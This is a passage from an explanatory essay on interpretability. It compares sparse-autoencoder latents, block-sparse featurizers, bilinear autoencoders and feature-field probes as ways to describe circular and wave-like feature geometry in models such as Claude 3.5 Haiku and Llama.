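A sparse autoencoder trained on the rotated stream should learn rotated directions with the same tuning curves, because its loss depends only on reconstruction error and total activation. The requirements that activations be sparse and nonnegative rule out rotating the list of latent activations instead, even though the decoder could be adjusted to keep the reconstruction unchanged. In the example, the one-day code has a total activation of 1, whereas the absolute activations of the wave code add up to between 2.0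 and 2.5, depending on the day. The localized version is therefore a result of the sparsity penalty, not the network.

### From bumps to waves and back

Gurnee and colleagues use a toy example to show how closely bumps and waves are related. They take 150 unit vectors, arranged in a circle so that each is similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. They then project the vectors onto the five dimensions that best preserve the similarities.

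In this arrangement, the similarity of two vectors depends only on their separation. A table of such similarities always has waves as its *eigenvectors*, the patterns into which we can split it. The five largest are a constant, a cosine and sine with one cycle around the circle, and a cosine and sine with two. If the original similarity has a narrow peak, all five have nearly equal weight. After the projection, the similarity at an angle $\theta$ is then roughly

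$$s(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{5}\big(1+2\cos\theta+2\cos 2\theta\big)$$

The table shows our calculation for an original similarity that reaches zero within 15 positions.

| Separation (positions out of 150) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in 150 dimensions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in 5 dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The projection has widened the peak and produced ringing. The five-dimensional curve also ripples when we plot three of its dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues see ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's average vectors for the character count, in the weight vectors of their classifiers, and in the decoder directions. The ringing grows stronger over the first four layers as the peaks become sharper.

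They also produced ringing in a simulation without choosing waves in advance. Each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve whose similarities rang twice. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

We can therefore think of the rippled curve as a set of waves that lacks the higher frequencies, or as a set of bumps that interfere because they share too few dimensions. If we threshold $s(\theta)$ by subtracting 0.2 and applying a ReLU, we get a single bump that reaches zero 25 positions from its centre. The encoder of a tuned latent does something similar.

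### Waves that come from the analysis

Principal component analysis can produce wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn (2023) showed this for data that vary smoothly and for data in which a pattern shifts in time or space. The cause is the same as in the toy example. When the similarity between two points depends mainly on how far apart they are, the components are waves, whatever process generated the data.

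Haiku's character count can be compared with a random walk of 150 points in a space of several thousand dimensions, where every step goes in a new random direction. The walk has no cycles, but its principal components are close to cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Their shares of the variance fall in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, and the first six add up to about 91%, not far below the 95% in Haiku. So neither the 95% figure nor the helix-like plot of Haiku's first three components is strong evidence of a wave-based code.

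The ringing is better evidence of structure. In a random walk, the similarity between two points (measured from the mean of the walk) falls below zero with distance and never becomes positive again, but in Haiku it rises back above zero. The boundary heads' alignment of the count with the line width appears in the model's weights, so it also doesn't depend on a plot of principal components.

Waves and circles can also come from the text that a model learns from. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. The names of neighbouring months tended to appear together. Principal component analysis of the raw data columns for the twelve months arranged the months in a circle before any network was trained.

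Small autoencoders trained to compress the data also arranged the months in a circle. In a simpler experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations were cyclic, the circle appeared only when the network had to compress them into fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, a network with a ReLU placed the features in opposite pairs instead. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect correlations in its text and a shortage of dimensions, whether or not the model computes anything by moving around the circle.

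### Periodic codes for numbers

Numbers have the most thoroughly studied wave-like code. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999 before any layer has processed them. A Fourier transform across the numbers showed spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models, and older word vectors such as GloVe. Even a list of how often each number occurs in text had the same spikes, probably because round numbers are more common.

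To find out when such a code is usable, Fu and colleagues trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit of a number from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, because the other differences between its number vectors obscured the periodic signal. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each occurs, a transformer still developed the spikes, but its classifiers scored at chance.

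They also prove that power at a period is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the remainder. In a special case of the construction in their proof, each number $n$ sits at distance $n$ along one direction, as on the ordinary number line. These vectors have exactly as much power at period 10 as a code that stores only the last digit. But numbers that end in 7 are spread along the whole line, so no linear classifier can separate them from the rest.

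A periodic code and a family of tuned latents can describe the same vectors. The latents in Llama 3.1-8B that peak every ten years each respond to a limited stretch of a circle with period 10, so each tuning curve is a bump on that circle. The generalised helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found adds a direction for the size of the number, which separates 1917 from 1927. The periodic code uses two dimensions per period, whereas a family with one latent for each last digit needs ten latents.

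### Blocks, quadratic functions and fields

Subspace capture needs a fixed group of latents, which standard dictionary training doesn't guarantee. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun present methods with such groups built in. In the simplest version, a linear encoder produces blocks of coordinates, and the method keeps only the few blocks with the largest Euclidean norms. Active blocks have no ReLU, so their coordinates can be positive or negative. Rotating the coordinates within a block, with a matching change to the decoder, changes neither the selection of blocks nor the reconstruction, so the method doesn't commit to one set of tuning curves within a block.

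On synthetic manifolds, a block recovered the original shapes better than an equal number of the best latents from a standard sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues then trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. When they gave DINOv3's blocks 16 dimensions each, a block rarely used more than about four. In the image generator, moving through one block's subspace produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

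Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1. A single block covered all orientations of a curve. As the curve made a full turn, some of the block's coordinates went through one cycle and others went through two or more. We would expect such waves from any smooth closed path through the block's space. However, the two-cycle wave has independent support, because Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that some curve neurons respond again after 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the sparse latents both give a fragmented view of one continuous space. This seems too strong to us for the neurons, because each has its own ReLU.

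A different approach replaces the threshold with multiplication. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two linear readouts:

$$f_j(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{l}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

On a unit circle around the origin, with the two readout directions at the angles $a$ and $b$, this becomes

$$f_j(\varphi)=\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a-b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\varphi-a-b)$$

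A single latent therefore has two equal peaks on opposite sides of the circle and can't respond to just one value. Combinations are more useful. The sum of two such latents, $x_1^2+x_2^2$, is constant around the circle and changes when we leave it, so it describes the whole manifold.

Any weighted sum of these latents is another quadratic function, so Dooms and Gauderis can look for manifolds in the autoencoder's weights without first collecting the inputs that activate each latent. One subspace they found arranges the first digits of years in a circle not centred on the origin. This offset adds a one-cycle wave to a latent's response, which can separate opposite points. They present this work as an initial step and do not test whether the language model computes with these quadratic functions.

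The remaining alternative keeps linear probes but treats them as one object. Yocum, Allen and colleagues, in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, define a *feature field* as a feature whose value is a function over a continuous domain. A linear field probe assigns a direction $\boldsymbol{\Psi}(z)$ to every value $z$ in the domain and computes

$$F(\mathbf{x},z)=\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Psi}(z)$$

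For a single activation vector, this gives a curve over all values of $z$, such as how strongly the vector indicates each possible character count. If we fix $z$ and vary the input instead, we get the tuning curve of one probe. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the embedding determines which functions a linear readout can produce. For example, a linear readout of a flat circle can produce only one broad wave.

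Sarfati and colleagues tested the idea on the vectors that represent the mean of a list of numbers in Llama-3.2-1B. They trained probes for nine means from 300 to 700, with an accuracy of 87% in the first layer and 99% in the last. Although the training didn't require the probes to be related, they could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. Interpolation would make no sense for unrelated classes such as cats, dogs and horses. They also point out that the probe directions describe how to read the mean and can be arranged differently from the activations themselves.

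### Is the unit a latent, a group or a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues hold that latents and manifolds are dual descriptions of the same object. The activations of ten latents specify a character count, and so does a position along the curve. They used the latents to get oriented, the curve to explain how attention heads build and use the count, and the classifiers to analyse the weights. The six-dimensional subspace was best for interventions.

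They don't consider the descriptions equally simple, though. A dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces with many interactions, and they call the burden this puts on researchers a *complexity tax*. Describing the curve directly reduces that burden, but it takes researchers a lot of time and is practical mainly for variables they already know how to measure.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the group of latents, rather than the single latent, as the unit of meaning, because each latent covers only a patch of the manifold. Goodfire recalls that researchers had initially hoped each direction would represent a single concept.

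*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that even a perfect list of what every latent means and when it is active would not explain how the latents' directions are arranged. If we used that list to build a new activation space with the directions placed almost at random, the days of the week would no longer lie in order around a circle, and a model could do less with them. Publishing the decoder matrix as well would not explain the arrangement, because nobody understands the numbers in it.

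The post also suggests why sparse autoencoders might work well without finding the right units. If a space arranges sentences by meaning, sentences about blue things will form a cluster, and so will sentences about boats. These clusters are real, but they result from how the space is organised and are not its basic parts. The latents of a successful autoencoder might be similar by-products.

Gurnee and colleagues defend single latents by citing the agreement between their three crosscoders and the help that latents gave them in finding the relevant variables. They think latents and attribution graphs may give a true description of the model's computation that researchers can find automatically. We think this is a good case for using latents to discover variables, but a weaker one for treating each latent as a separate part of the computation, because a true description can still divide a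 single object into more pieces than necessary.

### Which description is shorter?

Penalizing complexity favors the simplest adequate description. *Minimum description length* makes this precise by counting the bits needed to state the description and then encode the data using it. Fel and colleagues report that block-sparse featurizers explain the activations of vision models better and with a lower description length.

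The result of such a comparison depends on how well the block size suits the data. In the table's invented example, every dictionary has 32,768 directions in total, and we store each coordinate of a day of the week with 8 bits.

| Code for one day | Bits to name the active units | Bits for the coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Four latents | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| One block of 2 dimensions | 14 | 16 | 30 |
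| One block of 16 dimensions | 11 | 128 | 139 |

A two-dimensional block, which matches the circle, gives the shortest code, and a 16-dimensional block gives the longest unless we can store coordinates near zero in few bits. Since Fel and colleagues found that most visual concepts used two to four dimensions, a single block size can't suit all of them equally well.

The same reasoning applies to computations. If the curves for the count and the line width each consisted of exactly three circles, we could replace a boundary head's table of 100 weights between latents with three angles and three strengths. The real curves don't fit this form exactly, so the shorter description would need corrections.

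A short description may still fail to match what the model does. For example, Llama 3.1-8B could use a half-turn to add six months, but it doesn't. Comparing candidate shapes has the same limitation. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* introduces a method for testing whether a circle, a line or a set of clusters fits a variable best, and finds different shapes for different features in temporal reasoning. The best-fitting shape describes how the vectors are arranged, but showing that later layers use the arrangement requires an intervention.

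### What survives retraining?

If a description reflects the network, it should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. The results from the three crosscoders for Haiku are encouraging, but the crosscoders differ in size, so they are not repeated runs of one design. Repeated runs would show whether the ten peaks fall at the same counts each time. For Llama 3.1-8B, the layout of a variable was much more consistent across autoencoders than the latents were, which favours describing the group or the curve rather than the individual latents.

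Bilinear autoencoders are easier to compare with each other. Dooms and Gauderis can compute the similarity between two of them exactly from their weights, whereas the result of comparing their activations depends on the sample of text.

Researchers can also retrain the network itself, but a pattern that reappears after retraining is weak evidence on its own. The spikes that Fu and colleagues found recur in almost any system that learns from natural text, including the LSTM whose periodic signal a linear classifier can't use. Principal components of smooth data would also show waves every time. A stable pattern is stronger evidence if it disappears in a control, as the linearly readable last digit did when the numbers in the text were random.

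The Apollo Research post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* suggests another restriction, which is to look only for structure the model could compute with. A very flexible probe may find patterns in the activations that no later layer can read. By this standard, a last digit that a linear classifier can read is a better candidate than one visible only in a Fourier spectrum. But later layers may not use a pattern even if they could read it.

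### Where the descriptions make different predictions

All accurate descriptions agree on the curve itself, so interventions can distinguish them only if their predictions differ off the curve. One such intervention could be to shorten the vector. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 and each latent has a threshold of 0.5. If we halve the part of the vector that represents Wednesday, no latent in the family activates. In the wave description, the vector still represents Wednesday, at half the strength.

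A researcher could gradually shorten this part of the vector and record the probability that the model continues with the correct day. A sudden drop at the latents' threshold would support the description in terms of localized pieces, while a gradual decline would fit the waves better. A sudden drop at some other length would suggest that the network has a different threshold, which the dictionary does not capture.

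Inputs with two values provide another test. If a model represented "Tuesday and Thursday" by adding the two days' vectors on a flat circle, the sum would point exactly to Wednesday, with 1.25 times the usual length. No description could recover the two days from this vector, because a strongly represented Wednesday would have the same one. The Wednesday latent would be the most active in the family, although the text never mentions Wednesday.

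A second circle with two cycles per week distinguishes Tuesday and Thursday together from a strong Wednesday. On this circle, the sum for Tuesday and Thursday has a length of 0.45 and points away from Wednesday, whereas a strong Wednesday would point towards it. If the network instead had a separate, orthogonal direction for each day, both days' directions would be present at once. We could therefore use sentences that mention two days to test whether the model has a flat circle, a more complex curve or a separate direction for each day.

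Prieto and colleagues describe a related effect in their autoencoders, where several months can be present at once. Because December and Christmas tend to appear together, the direction for "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel. Vectors on a circle should behave this way, but the autoencoders are much simpler than a language model.

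In a language model, the two days would first appear on different tokens, and attention heads could retrieve each one separately without adding them. The test would therefore have to use a later token whose activation vector represents both days.
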